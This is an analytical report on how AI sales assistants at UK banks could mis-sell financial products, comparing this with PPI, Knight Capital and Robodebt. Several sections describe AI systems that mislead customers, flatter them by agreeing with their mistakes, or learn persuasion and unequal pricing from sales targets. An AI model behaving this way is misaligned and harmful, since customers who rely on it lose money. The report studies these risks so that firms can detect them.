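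As a safeguard, a firm must hold back the suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, something that indicates the suggestion may not suit the customer. This covers relevant information that the firm holds and the support team could readily obtain. Details from a mortgage application several years earlier would not necessarily count, because that team might have no easy way to see them. A bank that connects an AI assistant to all its records could find it harder to rely on that exception.

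Customers also reveal more in a chat than on a form. They may mention something the form didn't cover, such as a coming divorce. If the new fact suggests the fund may be unsuitable, the firm has to stop or look for a different segment that fits.

The rules also let a firm recommend its own products, but bar it from naming a particular annuity or advising anyone to combine pensions. According to the law firm Linklaters, the FCA lightened the regime in two ways. It does not require firms to monitor individual customers' outcomes after a suggestion, and it dropped a proposal that firms ensure customers understand how the firm is paid for the service. Both changes make targeted support cheaper to provide, but they also make firms less likely to notice a bad suggestion and customers less likely to notice a conflict of interest. International Adviser reported that customers who receive an unsuitable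 suggestion can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

Few firms had entered the regime by the summer. Thirteen had applied for permission, up from seven in March, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026). Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026) reported that the money app Plum obtained permission in October and planned to deliver its service through AI.

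Targeted support is well suited to software. A firm can define customer segments with fixed rules and use a generative model only for the conversation, so the model cannot make up its own recommendation. The model could still misread an answer and put someone in the wrong segment. A mistake in a segment's definition would be worse, since every customer in that segment would receive the same unsuitable suggestion.

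PPI would largely fall outside this lighter regime, because a firm that makes suggestions about general insurance, including short-term cover for illness and unemployment, must follow the FCA's ordinary rules on insurance advice.

### False statements about a product

A language model generates text from patterns in its training data and from any documents it receives with the question. It can produce a fluent but false sentence about a fee or an exclusion. Errors are more likely if its information is out of date, comes from another country or is missing.

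In 2026 the consumer organisation Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, and to the AI summaries in Google's search results. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy. Gemini had the highest average for accuracy, at 67 per cent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity had the lowest, at 58 per cent. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct.

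When Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT's answer included a product that did not exist. When it asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who had heart treatment 14 months ago and relied on that answer might not declare the treatment, and the insurer could then refuse a claim.

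Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own tests with web search on gave different results. Both objections weaken the rankings. In a broader test that Which? published in November 2025, Perplexity came first of six tools with 71 per cent, ahead of ChatGPT with 64 per cent. In the 2026 test the two tied for last place with 60 per cent. The earlier test had 40 questions and covered legal, health and consumer topics as well as money, so the lower scores do not show that the tools got worse. Still, one non-existent savings account shows that a chatbot can make this kind of error.

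These errors were not mis-selling, because Which? tested general chatbots whose makers were not selling the savings accounts or insurance in question. A user who loses money by following such an answer has no route to redress, according to the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. It quotes the Mills Review's finding that around 26 per cent of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice, although few realise they would have no redress. If a bank used the same model in its own app and it gave a customer the same false answer, the bank would be responsible. Albu reports that the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it.

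Firms can reduce false statements by giving a model approved product documents to answer from, or by limiting the questions it can take. But accurate answers may not be enough to prevent a bad choice. In one of two FCA pilots, people simulated choosing a savings account, and a chatbot answered predetermined questions with guidance written by a language model. Adding the chatbot to a page of questions and answers did not help people pick the right account, according to Mortgage Solutions (2025).

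### Missing or misread customer facts

A recommendation can be accurate but unsuitable because the seller does not know enough about the buyer. Which? also asked the five tools it tested how much the researchers could borrow for a mortgage, to see whether the tools would ask for missing facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit. Gemini and Google's search summary at first asked only for salary.

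The deposit can greatly change the answer. The researchers gave a salary of £35,000 and a deposit of £10,000. A lender that offers four and a half times salary would lend up to £157,500 on income alone. If it also required a 10 per cent deposit, £10,000 would be enough for a home worth at most £100,000, limiting the loan to £90,000.

The Lending Standards Board, which oversees voluntary standards for lenders, has tested systems that firms already use. It had 190 mystery shoppers try the webchat services of ten UK providers, some with human staff and some with chatbots. Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025) gives the results.

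| What the shoppers reported | Chatbot | Human webchat |
|---|---|---|
| It understood their circumstances | 35% | 74% |
| It addressed signs of vulnerability | 31% | 50% |
| It picked up signs of financial difficulty | 57% | 73% |

These are shoppers' impressions of customer service, and the test did not check whether anyone bought an unsuitable product. Some of the chatbots were also much simpler than current generative systems. Shoppers complained that they could not explain their problem freely, and 74 per cent of poor experiences involved conversations that used only templates. A generative assistant would let customers explain themselves, and might well understand them better. But with a template, the bank can check every sentence before a customer sees it.

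### Persuasion, agreement and unequal treatment

A bank can give an AI assistant a sales target by writing an instruction, training the model on conversations that ended in a sale, or trying different versions on customers and keeping the one that sells most. None of these requires telling the system to mislead people. If customers buy more when a product's exclusions come late in the conversation, selecting for sales will favour putting them late.

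In the same way, an assistant whose target is to retain customers could learn to stress the loss of a bonus rate to a customer who wants to leave, and not mention a better account elsewhere. Payments from third parties can also influence an answer, even if the assistant has learned no such behaviour. When Which? asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot's answer included a paid link to a company that buys homes quickly for cash, which often brings a lower price than selling on the open market.

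The evidence that AI systems learn to persuade customers is weaker than the evidence that they make false statements. Neither Which? nor the Lending Standards Board measured whether a chatbot changed what people bought, and the FCA's savings chatbot was meant to guide people rather than sell to them. Learned persuasion is plausible, but these tests cannot show how strong its effect would be in a real bank.

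An AI system could also mis-sell a product by agreeing with a customer's mistake. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly, so models tend to go along with the user. This tendency is known as sycophancy. Suppose a customer wrongly writes that a fund is guaranteed and asks for help moving a house deposit into it. If the assistant explains how to make the transfer without correcting the mistake, it helps the customer act on a false belief, as a human seller eager to please might.

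AI can also treat groups of customers unfairly. In *It's still not magic*, a report on AI risk for the London Foundation for Banking & Finance, Patel describes how finding patterns in richer data can identify good borrowers whom lenders used to overlook, but also people who are less profitable or cost more to serve. A lending model that never receives a customer's ethnicity may still use postcodes or spending patterns associated with ethnicity.

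A higher price or a refused loan may be unlawful discrimination or a breach of the Consumer Duty, even though neither is mis-selling in itself. The Duty is a set of FCA rules, in force since July 2023, that require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA Handbook requires firms to monitor whether any group of retail customers is getting different outcomes from the rest.

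### Wrongly refused claims and complaints

An insurer's AI system might misread a medical letter and reject a valid claim, or a bank's system might classify a complaint about a sale as a general query. Both errors happen after the sale, so they are not mis-selling in the narrow sense, but they can leave customers without redress and hide the original fault.

A model trained on past decisions may learn the mistakes in them. If a bank had trained a complaints model on its PPI decisions from late 2011, when the ombudsman was overturning most of the decisions that reached it, the model would have learned to reject people who deserved compensation. It could still have received an excellent score if the bank had tested only how closely it matched staff decisions.

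### A bank assistant that sells bill cover

Several of these faults can combine in a single sale. A hypothetical bank sells "bill cover" for £25 a month. The policy pays £800 a month for up to a year if the customer loses a job or is too ill to work. It excludes any condition treated in the two years before purchase and covers job loss only for employees. A product manager instructs the AI assistant in the bank's app to increase take-up of the policy.

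A 58-year-old customer opens the app to ask about a late payment fee. The assistant has access to her account, which shows uneven income and £800 rent, and it suggests bill cover. She is a self-employed hairdresser who had treatment for back pain last year. The assistant has no record of her employment status or medical history and does not ask about them.

She asks whether the policy would pay if her back stopped her working. The assistant replies that it covers illness and injury that prevent work, and that it would suit someone with her outgoings. This is an accurate summary of the cover but the wrong answer to her question. She buys the policy, pays £900 over three years, and then needs time off because of the same back problem. The insurer refuses her claim because of the exclusion, and she could never have claimed for redundancy either.

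The bank mis-sold the policy in two ways, by misleading her about the cover and by selling her something that did not suit her. It probably also gave her advice, rather than just information, when it described the policy as a good fit for her. One of the FCA's basic principles requires a firm to take reasonable care that its advice is suitable for a customer who is entitled to rely on its judgement. The bank did not take that care, since two questions would have revealed the problem. Even if the assistant had not recommended the policy, the bank would probably have breached the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to give customers the information they need.

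Preventing this sale would be cheap. Before the assistant could offer bill cover, the firm could use ordinary software to ask whether the customer is an employee and whether a doctor has treated them in the past two years. Anyone with a worrying answer would be sent to a member of staff. The firm would never use the generative model to determine eligibility. The questions would reduce sales, which is a drawback for the product manager.

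### Can software mis-sell without a bonus?

Bonuses and commission drove PPI sales, but an AI assistant is not paid and does not need to please a manager. It can also ask every customer the same eligibility questions, whereas a tired employee may be less consistent. On this view, replacing commission-driven staff with software removes one of the main causes of PPI mis-selling.

That would be true if the bank gave the software a different goal. But bonuses affected customers by rewarding whatever behaviour produced sales, and a bank can also select software by how much it sells. Suppose it tries two versions of the bill-cover assistant, each on a group of customers that includes 1,000 people interested in the policy, 250 of whom could never make a valid claim. The first version asks about health and employment, and sells 750 policies. The second skips those questions and sells 1,000.

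A manager who looks only at sales will choose the second version, because it sells a third more. All of the extra sales are to people who cannot claim. At £25 a month, these sales bring in £75,000 a year in premiums, and the manager may receive a bonus for the increase. The incentive to sell more has shifted from the person who talks to the customer to the people who choose the assistant.

The bank could judge the two versions by refused claims as well as sales, and the second would then look much worse. However, it knows its sales figures within days, while a refused claim may come years later, so a quick test could miss the harm from bad selling. It would do better to count how many buyers were eligible at the time of sale, which it can check immediately by asking a sample of them.

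Most of the routes have a counterpart in PPI, though not all of them are mis-selling.

| Route to harm | Nearest counterpart in PPI | Is it mis-selling? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Unbalanced accounts of the cover | Yes, if it misleads a buyer |
| Missing or misread facts | Failure to check eligibility | Yes, if the product does not suit the buyer |
| Persuasion learned from sales | Staff bonuses and sales targets | Only if it misleads, or leads to an unsuitable sale |
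| Agreement with a mistake | Borrowers who did not know they could buy cover elsewhere | Yes, if the firm confirms the mistake and sells on it |
| Unfair differences between groups | No close counterpart | Not in itself |
| Wrongful refusal | Unsound rejection of complaints | No, it happens after the sale |

PPI was so harmful partly because its price was high and competition was weak, and AI does not create those conditions. An assistant that offers a simple savings account can do much less damage, even if it explains the interest rate badly. The routes to mis-selling described above lead to large losses when a firm uses AI to sell a product that earns it a lot of money and gives customers little in return.

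### Evidence of harm to customers so far

Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA will act on AI failings it detected at more than 200 financial firms. That figure doesn't show how many customers bought the wrong product, because a firm may have weak oversight of an AI system that has so far treated its customers well.

Consumer tests by Which?, the Lending Standards Board and the FCA examined answers, impressions and simulated choices. None of them documented a customer who lost money because a UK financial firm's AI system had sold or recommended something unsuitable. The results make such a case easy to imagine, but they include no estimate of how many there have been.

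Real cases could also be hard to recognise. The hairdresser would probably complain that her insurer had refused to pay, and might not mention the conversation in the app three years earlier. Unless the bank had recorded which system handled the sale, it could refund her premiums without counting the case as an AI failure.

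## Could AI do in two weeks what took PPI years?

The sales, customer losses, discovery and redress in the PPI scandal all happened slowly. AI could greatly shorten some of these stages and leave others almost unchanged, so the compliance head's two weeks could be realistic for one stage and far too short for the rest.

### Four clocks

The sales clock measures how fast a firm makes bad sales. A bank needs months to recruit and train another thousand salespeople, but it can start another thousand copies of an AI assistant in minutes and change what all of them say overnight.

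But customers also have to agree to buy. Banks could email an offer to every customer in one night long before generative AI, and most people ignored such offers. An AI assistant may persuade more people because it can talk to each customer who shows interest, but it can't make people want to insure their bills hundreds of times as often. This limit doesn't apply to harmful decisions that need nobody's consent. An insurer's system could wrongly reject every claim that arrived in a fortnight, and an AI agent with access to an account could move the money itself.

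The loss clock, which measures how quickly customers lose money after the sale, depends mostly on the product. Someone who buys bill cover, the hypothetical £25-a-month policy, has paid £25 after a fortnight whether a person or a chatbot sold it. FCA rules give people who buy payment protection 30 days to cancel without penalty, so a bank that found its mistake within two weeks could undo the sales at little cost. An investment can lose money sooner because the whole sum is at risk from the first day.

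Some losses become unavoidable on the day of the sale but stay hidden for years. Suppose an AI assistant persuades a customer to replace an old illness insurance policy with a cheaper one. The old policy covers her back trouble because it began after she took the policy out, but the new one excludes it. Once she cancels the old policy, she may never get its terms back, and she will only discover the loss when she is too ill to work.

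AI could lengthen or shorten the time it takes to detect a problem. Staff may find a chatbot's faults harder to recognise than a bad sales script, but the bank can keep a full record of every conversation.

From 2011 to 2015, firms paid PPI customers roughly £180 million in redress a fortnight. At that pace, paying £38 billion would take about eight years. Software could find the affected customers and calculate what each is due much faster than the banks did for PPI. It would do less to reduce delays from court cases over what firms owe, which held up PPI redress and are now holding up motor finance redress.

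### £38 billion in a fortnight

City AM set the figure of £38 billion beside the two-week remark. Spread over twenty years, or about 520 fortnights, that is about £73 million a fortnight, so an AI system would have to do harm about 520 times as fast to match it in two weeks. It would also have to sell 45 million policies in that time, while firms selling PPI averaged about 86,000 a fortnight.

A simple formula shows what this would involve:

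**redress = customers reached × share wrongly treated × average loss**

If each wronged customer lost £1,000, close to the average PPI premium, a £38 billion bill would require 38 million of them, or seven in ten of the UK's roughly 55 million adults. If the system wronged only a quarter of its customers, it would need 152 million customers, nearly three times the number of adults in the country.

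If each person instead received the typical PPI payout of £2,000, the number of people needed would fall to 19 million, about a third of adults. But that payout often included years of interest, and a £1,000 refund would earn only about £3 in two weeks at the same 8 per cent rate.

Banks could contact enough people. FCA research for the Mills Review in April 2026 found that 98 per cent of UK adults had a day-to-day bank account. However, those accounts are spread across many banks, which offer different products and use different systems. To harm 38 million people in two weeks, several of the largest banks would have to make the same mistake at the same time, and an unusually large number of customers would have to accept what they were offered.

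### One large bank

Suppose instead that one bank has 10 million app users. In a fortnight, its AI assistant suggests bill cover to a million of them, and 100,000 buy it. The assistant doesn't ask about health or employment, and a quarter of the buyers could never make a valid claim. The bank has then mis-sold 25,000 policies. These assumptions favour the two-week claim, since the bank sells more policies than the whole industry did in an average fortnight of PPI sales.

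If the bank discovers the fault at the end of the fortnight, each of the 25,000 buyers has paid £25 and the bank owes them £625,000. If it stops selling then but does not identify the buyers for three years, each has paid £900 and the bank owes £22.5 million before interest. The sales are identical, but the delay makes the bill 36 times as large. The table adds a case in which the assistant wrongly recommends a fund to the same number of people.

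| What happens to the 25,000 customers | Average loss | Redress before interest |
|---|---|---|
| They buy bill cover, and the bank finds them after two weeks | £25 | £625,000 |
| They buy bill cover, and the bank finds them after three years | £900 | £22.5 million |
| They each put £10,000 into an unsuitable fund, which falls by a fifth | £2,000 | £50 million |

Doubling any input to the formula doubles the bill, but some inputs have more room to grow than others. The share wrongly treated can rise at most fourfold, from a quarter to 100%. The number of buyers could in theory rise a hundredfold, to all 10 million customers, though even a tenfold rise would mean one customer in ten buying the product within a fortnight. The average loss varies eightyfold within the table alone, and a person who wrongly gives up a guaranteed pension can lose tens of thousands of pounds.

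The average loss therefore matters most. It depends on which products the bank lets the assistant sell and how long customers keep them, and much less on how many conversations the assistant can hold at once.

For compensation to 25,000 customers to reach £38 billion, each would have to lose £1.52 million. Even if the bank mis-sold bill cover to all 10 million app customers and left them paying for three years, it would owe £9 billion before interest, about a quarter of the PPI total. That would still exceed the £7.5 billion the FCA expects lenders to pay over motor finance.

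### When one fault reaches everyone

A human seller who gives bad advice harms their own customers, but a faulty AI model can cause correlated failure, in which the same fault harms many customers or firms at once because they rely on the same system.

Suppose a bank has 5,000 sellers, and one in fifty habitually skips the health questions. About 2 per cent of customers aren't asked them, and the bank pays for a fairly steady number of complaints each year. Then suppose the bank replaces the sellers with a single AI assistant, and each new version has a 2 per cent chance of the same fault. The average harm is the same, but in most years nothing goes wrong, and occasionally the assistant skips the questions with every customer. The bank might run it for years and conclude from its clean record that it was safer than the staff.

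The contrast with PPI is less sharp than this example suggests, because PPI sellers went wrong for shared reasons. Their employers gave them similar training, the same bonuses and the same badly designed policies to sell. AI mainly adds speed. A new bonus scheme might take months to change how staff behave, whereas a software update can change every conversation on the day the bank installs it.

A shared supplier can also spread a fault across firms. If six banks buy their sales assistant from the same company, and that company releases an update that drops the question about employment, all six could start mis-selling that afternoon without anyone at the banks deciding to change anything. Once somebody noticed the fault, the supplier could withdraw the update just as quickly.

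Firms that share a supplier are most likely to mis-sell in the same way when the shared software is used directly in sales, such as a ready-made assistant or eligibility checker. Two banks that use the same language model give it different instructions and product documents, so it may make different mistakes for each. When a cloud company's data centre fails, the chatbots that run there go offline, so they can't mis-sell anything.

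### What UK firms had deployed by October 2026

The best evidence on how far firms have gone with AI is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys. The Bank conducted it with the FCA and published it on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, but only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents.

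| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Using AI of any kind | 86% |
| Using AI agents | 80% |
| Agents that carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for automated customer communications | 16% |

The first figure covers all the respondents, and the figures on agents come from the full survey.

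The 80 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these agents help staff to make decisions, and the most common kinds assist with office work and programming. The 2 per cent figure represents about two of the 105 firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9 per cent expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Those are the uses in which software could do harm without a customer first agreeing. The use of agents for customer communications is growing faster, with 34 per cent of firms already doing this or planning to.

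But a chatbot can mis-sell without broad autonomy. The survey also counts firms and systems rather than customers, so one of the two firms with highly autonomous agents might serve a few hundred people or several million. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems in the survey, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems.

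The findings on suppliers are more relevant to correlated failure. Outside companies supplied 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material (most important to the business), up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77 per cent for systems they had developed themselves, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If a supplier's update had introduced a fault, many of these firms would have struggled to find it by examining the software.

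The 53 per cent figure would be the same if every firm had a different supplier, so it does not show that firms depend on the same ones. The evidence of concentration is better for cloud services and computing power, where the three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported. But a failure there is more likely to interrupt sales than to cause mis-selling. High-materiality systems also made up only about 7 per cent of the total.

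The survey was also voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon pointed out when the survey opened, so firms chose whether to take part and described their own systems. Those using more AI may have been keener to answer, or firms with poor records may have stayed away. The regulators cautioned against direct comparisons with earlier years because the respondents and the scope had changed. Some of the rise from 35 to 53 per cent may therefore reflect who answered.

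Regulators worry about shared technology. Wraight quotes Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, as saying that when thousands of firms have the same providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described deeper interconnections "through common technologies and providers" and said recent incidents had illustrated how hard AI agents are to control. That passage was about cyber attacks and operational breakdowns. The report supports the general idea of correlated failure but provides no evidence that firms are mis-selling in unison.

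### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two older disasters show how harm can unfold when software repeats the same mistake on a large scale, though neither involved generative AI or mis-selling.

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, its software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out what happened.

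The fault was years old. Knight stopped using trading code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code started up and, without its counter, kept trading.

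Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They could have known sooner, because Knight's systems had been emailing employees about the error since 8.01, an hour and a half before trading began. Knight had not designed the 97 automatic emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's staff could not stop the problem quickly even after they noticed it. Knight had no control that would halt the software when losses or positions passed a limit, and no procedure for when staff should disconnect it. The software went on trading while they looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too.

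Knight is good evidence that an automated fault can do enormous damage before anyone understands it. But Knight could lose money so quickly because each order took effect almost immediately and the market priced the shares straight away. Customers take longer to decide whether to buy insurance, and the cost of a bad policy emerges over years.

Knight was also losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop within the hour. A firm that mis-sells products at first sees higher sales, so it has less reason to stop.

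### Robodebt's four and a half years

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It shows that automated harm can continue for years after people start to complain.

The software compared the income that people had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, which it spread evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then spent six months out of work on benefits. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, and so treat the person as having hidden income while on benefits. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the recipient then had to disprove the debt or pay it.

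Automation made this fast. Shortly before Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. It raised A$1.73 billion of unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. If every notice had led to an unlawful debt of that size, two weeks of letters would have created about A$160 million of debt (£80 million to £100 million). The true figure must have been lower, because not every notice led to a debt. Still, a single government scheme that used a very simple calculation, and didn't need anyone to agree to buy anything, may have come near PPI's average of £73 million a fortnight.

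People paid much more slowly than the software created debts. A class action settlement in 2020 involved reimbursing more than A$720 million on about 430,000 debts, LSJ reports. The difference between that sum and the A$1.73 billion in debts suggests that much of the money was still unpaid when the scheme ended.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised one of the two departments involved that averaging income in this way "did not accord with legislation". *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, of the official inquiry, reports heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that the method was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year, but The Canberra Times reports that such hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish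 its decisions.

The national ombudsman began investigating in January 2017. The inquiry found that officials then behaved in ways "designed to mislead and impede" the ombudsman's investigation, which did not bring the illegality to light. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, about three years after public criticism became heavy.

The aftermath lasted longer than the scheme. The inquiry reported in July 2023 and referred six people for investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on those six, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026.

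Robodebt lasted because the people who could have stopped it wanted the savings, and because individual rulings did not reach anyone prepared to act on them. Technical complexity does not explain the delay, since anyone with a calculator could have checked the averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department systematically find significant tribunal decisions and bring them to its head's attention. PPI sales also continued long after the first warnings.

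A British bank has less power over its customers, who can leave, than a welfare agency has over people who depend on it. But Robodebt is closer to mis-selling than Knight is, because the organisation responsible expected to gain from the error and the losses fell on individuals who each saw only their own case.

### A liability created in weeks

The arithmetic rules out AI reproducing the whole of PPI in two weeks, but within a few weeks an AI system could create a large liability that takes years to turn into losses and payments. It could do this by signing customers up for products that cost them a little every month, or by persuading them to give up something they cannot get back.

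Suppose six banks like the one described earlier all use the same supplier's assistant. An update makes it recommend an unsuitable fund, and within a fortnight 100,000 customers at each bank invest £10,000 each. If the fund is wrong for a quarter of them and falls by a fifth, the banks owe £300 million to 150,000 people, which is less than 1 per cent of the PPI total. With ten times as many buyers, the banks would owe £3 billion, but customers would also have moved £60 billion of savings into one fund in 14 days, and someone would very probably have asked why.

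AI mis-selling could spread as widely across the industry as PPI did long before it cost as much or harmed as many people. Six banks received most of the complaints about PPI, and the six in this example begin mis-selling on the same day.

The total becomes comparable with past scandals if the fault lasts. At £300 million a fortnight, the six banks would owe £7.8 billion after a year, slightly more than the expected redress for motor finance. Reaching £38 billion would take almost five years at the same rate, and the banks would probably run out of willing customers first. Such a scandal could therefore plausibly begin within two weeks, but its size would depend mostly on how long it took somebody to stop it.

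## Would firms notice in time?

Banks have several ways of detecting mis-selling, but they built most of them to check on human staff. Premise 3 of Zango's argument is that such checks do not detect the harm AI can do. Whether that is right depends on what each check is designed to find and how quickly it produces results.

### How a bank checks its own sales

Suppose a bank's telephone staff sell the bill cover. Their team leaders listen to some calls each week and correct anyone who skips a question. Compliance officers, who do not report to the head of sales, sample calls and files, perhaps 100 a month, and check whether the seller stated the price, explained the exclusions and asked whether the customer was an employee. Internal auditors visit less often and review these checks, for example by asking whether compliance chose its sample fairly and whether anyone acted on the results.

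The bank also receives complaints and holds outcome data (figures on what happened to customers after they bought). Practice varies between firms, but the delays below are typical.

| Check | What it can reveal | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by team leaders | Individual sellers who skip questions or mislead people | Days or weeks |
| Compliance samples | Breaches of known rules | One to three months |
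| Internal audit | Weaknesses in the other checks | One to three years |
| Complaints | Harm that customers have noticed | Weeks to many years |
| Outcome data | Unusual patterns across all customers | Days for cancellations, years for refused claims |

Complaints are a poor early warning for insurance. In the earlier example, an AI assistant sold bill cover to 25,000 people who could never make a valid claim. If 2 per cent of them fall ill or lose work each year and try to claim, the insurer refuses about ten claims a week. If one in four of those people complains, the bank receives two or three complaints a week among all the others it gets. Somebody then has to realise that these complaints have the same cause.

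The FCA surveyed 38 firms in September 2025 on how well their customers understood what they were told. FIN.'s *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome* reports that good practice included using several sources of evidence and testing communications before and after launch. A bank that did this with an AI assistant would keep testing it after launch, which partly answers Nash's point that nobody can fully test such a system in advance.

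Replacing staff with software also removes an informal check. An employee who feels uneasy about selling unemployment cover to pensioners may tell a manager, a union or a newspaper. Thousands of copies of an AI assistant can make the same sale without anyone at the bank hearing about it.

### What the "mismatch" is

Compliance officers mostly look for breaches of existing written rules. But an AI system may cause harm through answers that each look acceptable, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will pass them all.

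Suppose the bank sells bill cover in two versions, at £15 and £25 a month, and either would suit most buyers. The assistant has learned to recommend the more expensive one 70 per cent of the time to customers whose messages contain spelling mistakes, and 40 per cent of the time to everyone else. Each conversation gets full marks when reviewed alone, because the product is suitable and the description is accurate. But if 100,000 people with poor spelling buy the policy, about 30,000 of them pay £10 a month more than they would have if the assistant had treated them like other customers, a total of £3.6 million a year. This might not be mis-selling in the narrow sense, but it would be hard to defend under the Consumer Duty.

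A bank can find this fault by comparing groups of customers, and FCA rules already require it to monitor whether some groups get different outcomes. The mismatch is therefore a weakness of firms that review conversations and do little else. It also does not apply to cruder faults, such as an assistant that never asks about employment. A reviewer can catch those with an ordinary checklist and no knowledge of AI.

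### What a monthly sample can catch

Cruder faults can still escape if the sample is too small. If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

**chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 1 per cent of conversations contain a fault and a reviewer reads 100, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The reviewer therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty conversation.

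| Conversations reviewed | Fault affects 1% | Fault affects 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A reviewer who sees the fault only once could put it down to chance, so recognising it may take at least two examples. The probability that a sample of 100 includes at least two is 26 per cent for the 1 per cent fault and about 0.5 per cent for the rarer one.

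Suppose the assistant has 200,000 conversations a month and compliance reads 100. The 1 per cent fault harms 2,000 people a month and takes 1.6 months on average to appear in a sample, by which time it has harmed about 3,200. The 0.1 per cent fault harms 200 people a month but takes ten and a half months to appear, so it harms about 2,100. The rarer fault harms about two-thirds as many people because it lasts so much longer. A bank that sampled human sellers' conversations at the same rate would have the same odds of catching a fault, but different sellers might at least make different mistakes.

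If the 0.1 per cent fault occurs only with self-employed customers, who account for one conversation in a hundred, it affects one in ten of their conversations. A random sample of 100 from all conversations still has only a 10 per cent chance of including an example, because the overall fault rate is the same. But if compliance staff read just 30 conversations with self-employed customers, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding the fault, slightly better than if they read 3,000 conversations at random.

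To do that, the bank has to suspect the right group and be able to identify its members. The assistant that sold cover to the hairdresser had no record that she was self-employed, so nobody could have put her conversation in the right group. Clustering can also make faults harder to find. If compliance samples only telephone calls, or only conversations from the first week of the month, it cannot find a fault that occurs only in other conversations.

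These sums weaken the two-week warning in one respect, because a fault big enough to cause a scandal is easy to find. In the bill-cover example, a quarter of the buyers could never claim, so a reviewer who checked the buyer's eligibility in ten sales would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one such buyer. Small samples miss rare faults, but rare faults do not cause a scandal on the scale of PPI unless they last for years or affect an enormous number of customers. The practical difficulty is timing, since a monthly review may not begin until the two weeks are over.

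### Firms that cannot list their AI tools

A bank can sample only the systems it knows about. An AI inventory lists every AI system a firm uses. A useful entry gives the system's purpose, the person responsible for it, the supplier and version, the data it receives, the customers it affects, the date of the last test and how to switch it off. Compliance staff need this information to choose what to review, complaints staff need it to link a grievance to a system, and managers need it when a supplier announces that an update was faulty.

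Several of the institutions Zango consulted could not list all their AI tools, for ordinary reasons. Staff paste work into public chatbots without telling anyone. Suppliers add AI features to software that a bank bought years earlier. Departments disagree about what counts as AI, so one may list a spreadsheet that predicts defaults while another leaves it out.

The admission is less alarming if the missing tools are minor. A bank is unlikely to lose track of an assistant that 200,000 customers use each month, because the assistant has a budget, a project team and sales figures. It is more likely to lose track of small tools, such as a chatbot that one adviser uses to draft letters. A bad letter can harm a customer, but one adviser's letters will not produce millions of claims.

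Some small tools matter more because they are part of the bank's own warning system. Suppose a supplier switches on an AI feature in the software that sorts complaints, and it files complaints about bill cover as general queries. The feature doesn't sell anything, so nobody thinks of it as a mis-selling risk. But the two or three complaints a week that might have exposed the sales assistant go to a team that doesn't look for patterns. If the feature is missing from the inventory, an investigator may take a long time to work out why so few complaints were recorded.

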